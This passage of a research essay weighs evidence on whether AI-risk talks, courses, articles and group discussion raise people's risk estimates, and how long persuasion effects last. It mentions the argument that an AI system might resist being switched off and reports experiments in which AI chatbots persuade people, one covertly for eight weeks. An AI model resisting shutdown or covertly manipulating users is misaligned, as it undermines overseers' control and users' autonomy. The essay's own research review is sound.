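Among people who knew a little, 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Random changes in people's answers can't explain this, because they would have gone in both directions. Among the experts, nobody gave a higher estimate and 20% gave a lower one. In a group of ten experts that would be two people, so this is poor evidence that the talk made experts less worried. There is stronger evidence that the more familiar people were with the topic, the less their estimates tended to rise. The correlation between familiarity and the change in estimate was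 −0.38, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such surveys.

This is the best evidence so far that the argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before. Vael Gates found at most a hint of this among AI researchers, and Costello and colleagues didn't find it for conspiracy beliefs. If the Harvard newcomers started near the audience's average of 50%, a rise of 12 points multiplied their odds by about 1.6, the same as in the Observatory's first study.

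However, newcomers also tend to have less settled opinions, and McDonald and Hanmer's results suggest that such people may be more likely to change their answer when asked the same question twice. If so, the pattern partly reflects how firmly people held their first answer, rather than how new the argument was to them.

More surprisingly, familiarity with the subject did not predict people's estimates before the event. If exposure to the arguments raises estimates and the increase lasts, people who knew the subject well should have arrived with higher estimates than people who knew only a little.

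Earlier exposure may have had no lasting effect on this audience, or newcomers and experts may have come for different reasons. Somebody who knows little about AI risk probably won't attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unless the idea already worries them. An expert might come because they're worried, know the book, or want to argue with it. This difference would raise the newcomers' average risk estimate and hide any effect of what the experts had read. The Harvard figures don't show which explanation is right, but the second seems likely enough that the result is only weak evidence against exposure having an effect.

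The experts' estimates started no closer to 100% than everyone else's, so a lack of room to rise doesn't explain why they didn't go up.

### How much of the rise came from the argument?

This audience was very unusual. Before the talk, its median estimate was ten times the median among AI researchers in the survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. Part of that gap may come from the instruction to assume largely unimpeded development. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 60% likely on that assumption, but also thinks there's an even chance that governments will step in and remove the danger. Their overall risk estimate is then 30%. If a talk raised their answer to the Harvard question from 60% to 70%, their overall estimate might rise only from 30% to 35%.

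About half of the people in the room are missing from the results. The before and after averages cover the same 89 people, so the rise was not caused by a change in who answered. But people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second form. If none of the other 91 changed their estimates, the average rise for the whole audience was about 3 points.

The survey also had no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people running it. The evidence suggesting that demand effects are small comes mostly from online surveys, where respondents haven't met the researcher.

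At the next talk, the organisers could ask a random half of the audience for their risk estimates on the way in and the other half on the way out. Nobody would answer twice, and because both halves come from the same audience, a difference between them could not be due to the kind of person who attends. This would not solve the problem of people leaving early or answering out of politeness.

Kestin and Soares did no follow-up, so nobody knows what these people believed a month later.

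### A debate with opponents on the stage

Soares had a moderator but no opposing speaker. At a debate in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds.

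Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that the sceptics won with a 3-point swing away from the motion. Another account puts the final vote for the motion at 61%, a fall of 6 points. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it's unclear how many people replied. A shift this small could come entirely from differences in who replied.

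A vote also misses a lot of persuasion, since a person who went from 1% to 10% during the debate might still have voted against the motion. Even so, the debate is no evidence that hearing the case for danger makes an audience more worried when two prominent researchers dispute it. That fits the first round of the AI Impacts polls, where people who read objections mostly lowered their estimates.

### Courses

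A course can cover much more of the argument than a talk. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety, runs courses of 25 to 40 hours and has more than 10,000 alumni. If exposure to the arguments explains the high risk estimates among people in AI safety, we would expect estimates to rise among people who take courses like these.

No provider appears to have published participants' risk estimates from before and after a course, whether the course was run by BlueDot, a university, a student fellowship or a summer programme. The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of short AI safety research events, surveyed participants' attitudes before and after some of the events, but offered to share the results only privately.

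The nearest thing to a before-and-after study is Anders (2011), *AGI threat persuasion study*. Anders describes spending three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes, trying to convince them that AGI would soon cause human extinction. Anders used both "rational and non-rational methods of persuasion" and tried to get the students to come up with the ideas themselves. Afterwards, the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact. Anders measured attitudes rather than probabilities, so the shift can't be converted into percentage points.

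*Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a forum discussion of the study, drew several criticisms from readers. One commenter suspected that a competent professor could make undergraduates more worried about any threat the professor believed in, and wanted control groups. Another suggested teaching a class that invading aliens will destroy the world. If those students also became more worried, the result would mostly show what a teacher can do in three sessions. Anders replied that the aim was to test a method of persuasion, not to see how students would respond to balanced evidence.

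A third commenter noticed that some students had answered only the second survey, and the tables treated their first estimate as zero, so their whole second answer counted as a change. Anders fixed the error, and the final conclusions stayed the same because they were based on students who had answered both surveys.

### Asking students at the end

Other organisers have asked participants at the end of a course whether it changed their view. In summer 2021, an effective altruism group in Cambridge ran a seven-week online seminar on AI safety for 168 people. Of the 83 who filled in the feedback form, 42% said they were now more concerned about AI risk, 49% reported no change, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure.

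About 35 people said they had become more concerned, which is 42% of those who answered but 21% of those who started. The true share is probably between the two. Like Wilson's pilot study, this result relies on people judging how their own views changed, which they do badly.

Some of the reasons people gave for becoming more or less worried had little to do with whether AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Some became more worried because they learned how few researchers work on the problem or saw few concrete paths to safety. A news article would rarely teach them either of these things. Some of those who became less worried said they now appreciated how much researchers disagree.

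The Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme, which the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, was much more intensive. Most of its students were undergraduates, and nearly half of those who finished spent more than 30 hours a week on it for about ten weeks. The readings included Carlsmith's report. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 44 of the 63 students who finished said the programme made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it made them think the problem was less important.

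All 63 students who finished the course answered, because their final stipend required it, but the 41 who had dropped out weren't asked. If none of those 41 came to see AI safety as more important, the share of students who did would fall from 70% to 42%, which would still be large.

Among the graduates, 90% had previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had already read a book on AI safety. These shares are high enough that at least about 20 of the 44 must have read such a book and still said the programme raised the importance of the problem for them. This is weak evidence against the idea that only newcomers respond, although importance isn't the same as probability. A student might keep a risk estimate of 10% but come to think the problem more important because they learned that useful work is possible.

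Woodside also asked graduates how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match their answers to anything they had written before the programme. Woodside says a future version of the programme should include more counterarguments, such as Katja Grace's.

### Careers, ratings and attendance

BlueDot Impact mostly publishes data on what its students do. In 2022 it offered 342 people places on its AI alignment course. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when they joined, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. The staff based these estimates on application forms, online profiles and a survey of alumni.

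The increase from 5% to 36% in two years doesn't measure persuasion, because 85 of the 105 people who moved into the field had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot believes the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20, who make up 6% of the 342, had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

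Those 20 are the most likely to have changed their minds about the risk, but they may not have. Someone could have applied to BlueDot already thinking AI was dangerous and learned on the course that the field had jobs for people like them. AI also advanced a lot between the start of 2022 and the start of 2024, and ChatGPT alone probably led some people to work on AI safety.

BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It also publishes attendance figures, ratings of the readings and counts of finished projects. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. Ratings averaged above 4 for every session except the second, "What is AI alignment?".

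That weak session was supposed to explain the danger. Jones names participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" as a common failure of the course, and some discussion leaders thought its focus on those risks wasn't clear enough. If BlueDot had measured risk estimates that summer and found no change, the reason might only have been that many students never properly understood the argument.

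There is even less evidence from universities. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) compares 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI with 175 who had not. Those who had taken one were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they expected AI to exceed human abilities sooner. But students were not randomly assigned to take a class, and people who expect AI to become very powerful have an obvious reason to take one.

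Holz and Evans taught a University of Chicago course on existential risks called "Are We Doomed?". The University of Chicago Magazine judged from the final projects that many students left with hope. Someone can be hopeful and still give a high risk estimate, because they can think a disaster is fairly likely but believe people can prevent it.

Some students resist the argument altogether. A teacher who posts as dvd writes in *dvd's Shortform* that nearly all of their students would happily pause AI today, but none because of catastrophic risk. When the teacher pressed them to take the argument seriously, students in separate discussions concluded that existential risk was probably a good thing, because AI leaders who feared for their own lives might not build systems that take everyone's jobs. This is only an anecdote, but these students would have looked persuaded by the risk argument if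 a questionnaire had asked only whether they supported a pause.

### Why a rise after a course would be hard to interpret

If BlueDot asked everyone on a course for a risk estimate in the first and last weeks, and the average went up, it would still be difficult to say why.

Students are already concerned about AI risk when they start the course. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page for the course most people take first, addresses readers who have "read some essays, watched the talks" and doubt that AI developers have a serious plan. The course could raise their estimates very little because they have already heard the main argument, or a lot because they are unusually receptive to it. Either way, the result would not apply to the average AI researcher.

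The first estimate may also be too high, because applicants to a selective course have a reason to sound worried and committed. The Cambridge organisers suspected that applicants would overstate their career plans, so they waited until the end of the seminar to ask people how likely they had been to pursue AI safety beforehand and how likely they were now. That removes the temptation to impress anyone, but it relies on memory. It would be better to ask after admission and before the first reading.

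Drop-out can also raise a class average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose twelve students start a course with a risk estimate of 10% and eight start with 40%, so the average is 22%. Eight of the twelve sceptics get bored and leave, and nobody's estimate changes. The remaining class has four people at 10% and eight at 40%, so its average is 30%. The course would seem to have raised estimates by 8 points, more than the Observatory's articles and videos did.

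This is an extreme case, because everyone who left was a sceptic. The share who left, 40%, is realistic, since Woodside lost 41 of 104 students. But those students mostly gave reasons such as health, family, other commitments and the difficulty of the material, and eight had plagiarised. None of the listed reasons was disagreement with the argument, though the 12 who wanted to spend their time on other things may have included some who found it unconvincing. If half of the sceptics and a quarter of the worried students in the invented class left, the average would rise from 22% to 25%. That 3-point rise is still more than twice the rise in the AI Impacts polls.

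Comparing finishers' final answers with their own first answers removes this error. In the invented class, the twelve who finished averaged 30% at both the start and the end. But this comparison doesn't show how the course would have affected those who left. If the twelve had each raised their estimates by 10 points, and the other eight wouldn't have changed theirs had they stayed, the average effect on everyone who enrolled would be 6 points.

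Most courses include group discussion, so a rise in risk estimates by the last week could come from the reading, the conversations or both. The Cambridge seminar combined about two hours of reading a week with an hour and a half of discussion in groups of about five, and some participants said the meetings helped them see the risk as a real concern rather than science fiction. BlueDot Impact also puts students into small groups with a facilitator.

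A course provider could avoid several of these problems with little extra work. The 2022 BlueDot course had 450 applicants for 342 places, and Woodside's programme had more than 450 for just over 100. The organisers could draw lots for the last places among applicants who were about equally suitable, then ask everyone in the draw for a risk estimate three months later, including those who had dropped out of the course. To separate the effect of reading from that of discussion, they could ask students for an estimate each week after the reading and again after the group meeting.

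## How long do the changes last, and do repeated exposures add up?

None of the studies described so far asked people for another risk estimate weeks after they read, watched or heard an argument. Gates's follow-up with AI researchers came closest. In it, 51% of them reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but Gates didn't ask for a probability. *AI x-risk in the news*, the Existential Risk Observatory's write-up of its April 2023 study, acknowledges that the study examined only short-term effects and calls for research that follows people over time.

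Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an article raises risk estimates by 4 points and half of that increase remains three months later. If the standard deviation of people's estimates is 20 points, a researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 2 points. Adjusting for people's first estimates would reduce that number, but probably not to near 50, the number of people who saw each of the Observatory's items.

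For now, the best guide is persuasion research on other subjects.

### Where "about half" comes from

Barten's *Paper Summary* says that about half of such effects persist, a figure the Existential Risk Observatory was already using before it ran either of its studies. In a report on two opinion pieces it had placed in Dutch newspapers in 2021, the Observatory wrote that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last.

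Those figures match press coverage of an experiment reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The NZ Herald, for example, reported that 65–70% of readers agreed with an op-ed's author, compared with 50% of the control group, and that the gap had shrunk by about half after 10 days. The Observatory's claim very probably comes from this one study.

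Coppock and colleagues recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk (the paper gives 3,567, which its *Errata* corrects) and randomly assigned them to read one of five real op-eds or none. Reading took two to four minutes. Everyone then answered questions on all five subjects, and again 10 and 30 days later without seeing the op-ed again. The op-eds had large effects on opinions about their own subject and almost none on the other four. About 52% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30.

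Coppock and colleagues had expected the effect to keep shrinking. If it had halved every 10 days, only an eighth would have been left after 30. They suggest that reading an op-ed puts the subject at the front of people's minds for a few days and also gives them information that they retain.

The experiment still differs a lot from a test of arguments about AI risk. All five op-eds argued for libertarian positions, on rail spending, climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street. Only the climate op-ed was about a global danger, and it criticised alarm about climate change. No participants gave probabilities, and the follow-up ended after a month.

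The claim that 15–20% of readers change their opinion is imprecise. Coppock and colleagues counted people as agreeing if they scored above the middle of the control group, so a very small shift in view could count as a change of opinion, while a large one might not.

Another problem is that the Observatory applies the figure to its own results. The op-ed experiment had a control group, so "half" means half of the change that the op-ed caused. But the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first study may come partly from asking people the same question twice, and there is no reason to expect half of that part to last.

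### Other follow-ups

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) analysed 18 experiments together, including the op-ed experiment. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained after about 10 days.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with an AI system that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

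*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers, and a control group chatted about a non-political topic. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their agreement once more. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

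Before their main experiment, Velez and Nikolovski also ran a smaller one in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke favourably of social media to half of them and gave the other half a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101 standard deviations.

| Material | Time since exposure | Share of the effect remaining |
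|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 experiments | About 10 days | 44% |
| Newspaper op-eds | 10 days | 52% |
| Favourable chatbot conversation about social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Newspaper op-eds | 30 days | 50% |
| Political conversation with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Policy conversation with a human persuader | 5–10 months | 5% |
| Policy conversation with an AI system | 5–10 months | 14% |

Much of the variation in the table comes from how long after reading the effect was measured. The op-eds' effect barely changed between day 10 and day 30, but the 2026 results make it doubtful that such an effect stays level for a year. A slow decline would fit both results. If 40% of an effect remains after one month and 14% after ten, it is halving about every six months. This estimate compares two different experiments, so the true pattern could be quite different.

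The estimates in the last two rows are also imprecise. Given the margin of error around the 1.9 points, between 3% and 26% of the AI systems' effect may have lasted. For the human persuaders, the range is 0% to about 25%, so the results don't show that changes of mind last longer when an AI system produces them.

These follow-ups weaken the case for demand effects. People who were only trying to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer months later, when nobody had just tried to persuade them. In the op-ed experiment, some participants read a second op-ed at the 10-day survey. This would have confused anyone trying to guess the expected answers, but it made very little difference.

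### Why some effects last longer than others

Coppock's 18 experiments all measured the effect again after about 10 days, but how much of it remained varied widely. Research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of their initial effect, and short videos about the minimum wage kept 62%. The news that economists agree on a policy kept only 15%, and describing gun control in terms of either public safety or individual rights had no remaining effect.

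Coppock explains this by distinguishing reasons from the weight people give them. A house buyer may know that a house is cheap and on a noisy road. An advertisement that stresses the price makes the price count for more that afternoon. A surveyor's report that the roof is rotten gives the buyer a new reason, which they will probably still have next week. Coppock used this distinction to predict how well the effect in each experiment would last. On average, 58% of the effect remained in the experiments where he expected it to last well, 34% in the middle group, and 18% where he expected it to fade.

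This is decent support for the theory, though Coppock sorted the experiments himself, knew from earlier research how one of them would turn out, and says that in hindsight he would have classified some differently. The size of an effect on the first day was almost unrelated to the share of it that remained, so the Yudkowsky article, which raised risk estimates by 11 points, may lose as large a share of its effect as the articles that raised them by 4.

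If Coppock is right, the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off should have a fairly lasting effect on someone who has never heard it. A frightening tone should matter less after a week or two. The news that famous scientists are worried should also matter less by then, if it works like the news about economists. Effects on the Observatory's preferred measure, whether people list AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, may fade especially fast, because people's answers depend so much on what comes to mind.

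But new information doesn't guarantee a lasting change. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and most of their effect was gone within ten months, perhaps because few people could remember that many claims about a policy for so long.

Personal relevance may also affect how long the changes last. In an earlier version of their conspiracy experiments, published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect was still present two months later. Each participant there had chosen a theory they believed, whereas the researchers or the debaters picked the subjects of the 2026 policy conversations.

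Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the effect of AI persuaders faded no faster than that of human persuaders, even though the AI systems left people little chance to think of objections. The AI systems replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, while the humans wrote about 50 words at a time. This result doesn't fit easily with older research suggesting that changes of mind last longer when people have thought them through, as one would expect them to do with a belief of their own.

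What people hear afterwards also affects how long a change lasts. Someone who reads about AI risk in 2026 will soon come across both sceptics and news of incidents, whereas someone who reads an op-ed about rail funding may not see the opposing case for months. News of incidents could keep a reader's estimate high, but it could also raise the control group's estimate to the same level. Measured retention would then be zero, even though no reader had gone back to their old view, because the article had only persuaded its readers a few months before the news persuaded the control group.

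Finally, follow-ups include only the people who return. In the op-ed experiment, 84% came back after 10 days and 69% after 30. In the 2026 study, about 69% came back. Return rates didn't clearly differ between groups in either study, which makes a serious bias less likely. But people who keep answering surveys may read more carefully and remember more than those who stop. If so, follow-ups overstate how long the effect lasts in everyone else.

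### Does more reading add up?

People in AI safety have usually read more than one article about AI risk. A second article could raise a reader's estimate further by supplying a new argument, or it could just remind them of the first and stop its effect from fading. Either way, regular readers would have higher estimates than people who stopped after one article, but only new arguments would keep raising those estimates.

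Within a single sitting, more material persuades people more, with diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some people a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of a nine-minute conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive, which implies a change of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message.

In the 2026 experiments, too, an AI system that made three times as many factual claims was only about 40% more persuasive. The unrestricted system made about 37 claims per conversation and moved people by about 14 points. When researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and still moved people by about 10 points. The tenth essay someone reads on AI risk may likewise change their estimate much less than the first, particularly if it repeats the argument about unintended goals.

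Velez and Nikolovski's main experiment is the most direct test of repeated persuasion over several weeks. For eight weeks, a chatbot that people were using for ordinary tasks argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. This hidden persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation.

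Velez and Nikolovski also asked participants about basic income in seven weekly surveys. The gap between the persuaded group and the others stayed close to zero in all seven, with no clear upward trend, even though they changed the platform after five weeks to make the subject come up more often. If small amounts of persuasion added up, the gap should have widened.

But participants were exposed to very little persuasion. Four in ten of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. When it did, it used about 54 words in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants with the most openings for the subject averaged about 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that repeated exposures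 don't add up, because the two groups differed by only about one brief conversation.

Timing probably explains part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Velez and Nikolovski measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas some of the chatbot's remarks were weeks old by the final survey. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had done so within the previous week. The effect appears to fade quickly, but people who discussed money or work just before the survey may have differed from the rest in other ways.

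The experiment only partly resembles choosing to read about AI risk. A reader may spend an hour on a text that sets out every step of the argument, which a chatbot can't do in a passing remark during a conversation about something else. Readers also pick authors they find interesting and may already lean towards the conclusion, while the chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side if they had none. These differences should make the reading more persuasive than the chatbot. The experiment is a better guide to how occasional headlines about AI and extinction affect people.

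In an older field experiment described by Coppock and colleagues, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan randomly sent some Virginia residents the Washington Post, others the more conservative Washington Times, and others neither. They found little sign that the newspapers changed opinions about political events, although both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Many households may not have read the paper they were sent, so this too is mainly evidence about material people didn't ask for.

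To test this properly for AI risk, researchers would randomly assign people to read nothing on the subject, one article, or a different article every two weeks for three months. They would then ask everyone for a risk estimate three months after the last article. Another group could read the same article six times. If that group's estimates were as high as those of the people who read six different articles, reminders would explain the whole effect of reading more articles.

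### A reasonable range for AI risk

If someone reads one article about AI risk and nothing more, 30% to 60% of its effect on their risk estimate will probably remain after a month. After most of a year, the remaining effect is likely to be between almost nothing and about a quarter. These percentages refer to the change the article itself caused, which may be much smaller than the total rise between the person's estimates before and after reading.

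The one-month range is better supported, because results from three experiments with different material fall inside it or at its edge. The later range depends almost entirely on the 2026 study. Neither range is based on measurements of people's probability of a catastrophe. A particular text's effect could also fall far outside these ranges, since the share of the initial effect remaining after about 10 days in Coppock's results runs from nothing to more than 90%. The effect of arguments about AI risk could last unusually long because they are new to many people and the news keeps reminding people of them, but it could also fade unusually fast because the arguments rarely affect anything people do.

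The ranges are less informative about people who keep reading. How high their estimates can climb depends on whether the fading stops. If a third of every rise were permanent, each new argument would add a lasting increase. A steady reader's estimate will instead level off if every rise keeps shrinking, because each month's reading will eventually only replace what has faded.

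## Does discussion add anything to reading?

People in AI safety read about AI risk and also discuss it, often with colleagues who are also worried. Their higher estimates could come partly from reading and partly from discussion. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to compare people who only read the arguments with people who also discuss them afterward.

To measure what discussion adds, a study needs a comparison group that reads the same article but doesn't discuss it. Suppose readers' estimates rise from 10% to 15% after an article, and to 18% after an hour discussing it. If similar readers spend that hour thinking about the article by themselves and reach 17%, the discussion added only 1 percentage point.

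### What a group supplies besides arguments

In a discussion, people hear new arguments, learn what others think and state their own view aloud. A book can supply the arguments just as well, so discussion adds little to reading if most of its effect comes from the arguments.

In the 1970s the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tested whether arguments alone could explain group polarization. Researchers at the time often studied polarization with imaginary dilemmas. For example, participants might read about an engineer thinking of leaving a secure job for a risky new company, then give the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should move.

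In an experiment published in 1975, Burnstein and Vinokur told students what other people had chosen in a dilemma. Some students then wrote arguments about that dilemma, while others had to write about a different one. Only the first group changed their choices. Apparently, learning what others had chosen mattered because it led students to think of reasons for those choices.

In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur concluded from several of their studies that arguments alone adequately explain why people's attitudes shift during discussion. They were answering a critique by Sanders and Baron, who had argued that people shift because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments only make the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that both processes contribute,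 and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

AI risk may be an exception because the probability of an AI catastrophe is very ambiguous. *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) proposed that other people's positions influence us more when a question is ambiguous, so learning that respected colleagues say 30% could have an unusually large effect. People can also learn others' estimates by reading, since many people in AI safety publish theirs.

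Stating a view repeatedly may also make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often they heard the others talk about it. Members who expressed their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. Someone who reads about AI risk but never mentions it to anybody would not experience this effect, though writing a weekly blog about it might produce it.

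### Evidence from citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small, varied group of people who hear witnesses on a public issue, discuss it and reach a joint conclusion. Researchers who survey the jurors after each phase can see when opinions changed.

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia. The jury spent four days on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a rainforest, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. Most of the change in the jurors' opinions happened while they were receiving information, before formal discussion began.

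The information phase was very different from reading alone, though, because jurors questioned witnesses, talked among themselves, and knew they would later have to defend their views to one another. This phase also came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer doubt that order and length explain the result, because opinions didn't change continuously or in proportion to the time spent. The study had 12 jurors and no control group, so it is hard to be sure.

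Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, repeated the test with 47 jurors in three Scottish towns. Each jury heard evidence about windfarms on one Saturday and discussed it on another, two or three weeks later, so the two phases were about equally long. The table shows how the jurors' average opinion changed. Negative numbers mean jurors became less favourable.

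| Opinion | Scale | After the day of evidence | During the break | After the day of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy | −12 to 12 | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Windfarms in the area | −14 to 14 | −2.36 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| Windfarm planning | −14 to 14 | −2.23 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

At least three quarters of the overall change on each scale came on the day of evidence. These are averages, so jurors could have moved in opposite directions during the discussion and cancelled each other out. The evidence also came first in every jury, and discussion might have changed opinions more if it had come first.

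One of the juries was fairly like-minded by the time its discussion began. In Helensburgh, where a windfarm proposal was in its early stages, jurors averaged −6.4 on the first scale at the start of the second day. After the discussion they averaged −8.2, a shift consistent with group polarization. But their opinions on planning hardly changed, and their opinions on local windfarms became slightly milder. With only 14 jurors, the fall on the first scale may be due to chance.

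### Experiments that varied discussion

A Deliberative Poll gives a larger group of citizens balanced briefing materials, small-group discussions and sessions with experts. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin, Green and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment within a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing among local towns before the expansion of an airport, and the other half did the reverse. Halfway through, everyone had been able to read the same materials, but only half had discussed revenue sharing.

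*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, from the research centre J-PAL, reports that most of the change in opinions about revenue sharing came from the discussions rather than from the briefing materials or casual conversation. Discussion changed opinions about the airport less, probably because people had already heard and talked a lot about it. Discussing AI risk might likewise change newcomers' risk estimates a good deal and those of people in AI safety very little.

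A much larger experiment took place in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 people about how the country should use it. Some people, chosen at random, watched a 30-minute video about the options. The researchers also invited a random selection of these viewers to a two-day event with small-group discussions and expert panels.

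The video alone increased people's knowledge but had no detectable effect on their opinions on any of five policy questions. People who were also invited to the event became more supportive of exporting the gas, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less supportive of distributing the revenue as cash, by 0.29. Allowing for the margins of error, the video alone probably accounts for less than half of either change.

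Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the jury results comes from how the researchers divided up the process. In Scotland, questioning expert witnesses counted as part of the information phase. In Tanzania it was part of the event, so Sandefur and colleagues' comparison counts anything people learned from the experts as an effect of discussion. Both sets of results would make sense if hearing and questioning experts produced most of the change in people's views.

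Some of the video's effect may also have faded before Sandefur and colleagues measured opinions. They did so weeks after the event, and people had watched the video even earlier.

A study in Ireland compared members of a citizens' assembly with people who received the same information packs but did not meet to discuss them. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter call it a quasi-experiment in *Does talking matter?*, meaning that people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Thompson and colleagues report that those who only received the packs changed their opinions less. Some may not have read the packs very carefully, because they had no meeting to prepare for.

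Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, dealt with that problem by making people spend time on the material. They analysed answers from 402 constituents of two US senators, who were randomly assigned to three groups. One group discussed immigration policy online in small groups for 45 minutes to an hour. Another worked through the same videos and policy choices alone, in a survey that made them wait before moving on. A control group had access to the same information but could easily skip it.

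Afterwards, participants said whether they had learned something, gained respect for the other side or changed their views. People who had discussed immigration scored 9 percentage points higher on these questions than the control group, and those who had worked alone scored 5 points higher. So working alone produced more than half the effect of discussion. On a factual quiz, those who had worked alone did slightly better than the discussion group, though chance could explain the difference.

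These answers are the kind of self-report that Graham and Coppock found unreliable, and they don't show how far anyone's opinion on immigration moved. The discussion group also spent much longer on the subject, since the solitary survey took only 10 to 20 minutes. Another 32 people took part in a discussion but didn't complete the survey afterwards. If they benefited least, the results exaggerate the benefit of discussion.

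### Forecasters who debated AI risk

In two forecasting projects, people with very different estimates of AI risk debated each other. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It rewarded 169 superforecasters and experts for persuading one another as well as for careful forecasts.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that superforecasters' and experts' estimates converged very little during a forecasting tournament, despite months of debate and millions of words. They disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and neither group moved much in response to the other's estimates. At the end, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

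The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The superforecasters' resistance therefore didn't reflect a better sense of how fast AI would advance. This doesn't show that their extinction estimates were too low, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think extinction unlikely.

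The Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading background material, making forecasts and talking online and by video. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community.

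| Group | Median time spent | Median risk estimate at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 hours | 25% | 20% |

The two groups' odds changed by similar proportions. The concerned group's fall of 5 percentage points cut its odds by a quarter, and the sceptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points raised theirs by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 200 times as high at the end.

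Even these small changes may have had little to do with the discussion. Many participants did not attribute their new estimates to arguments they heard during the project. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Similar people who didn't take part might have lowered their estimates too.

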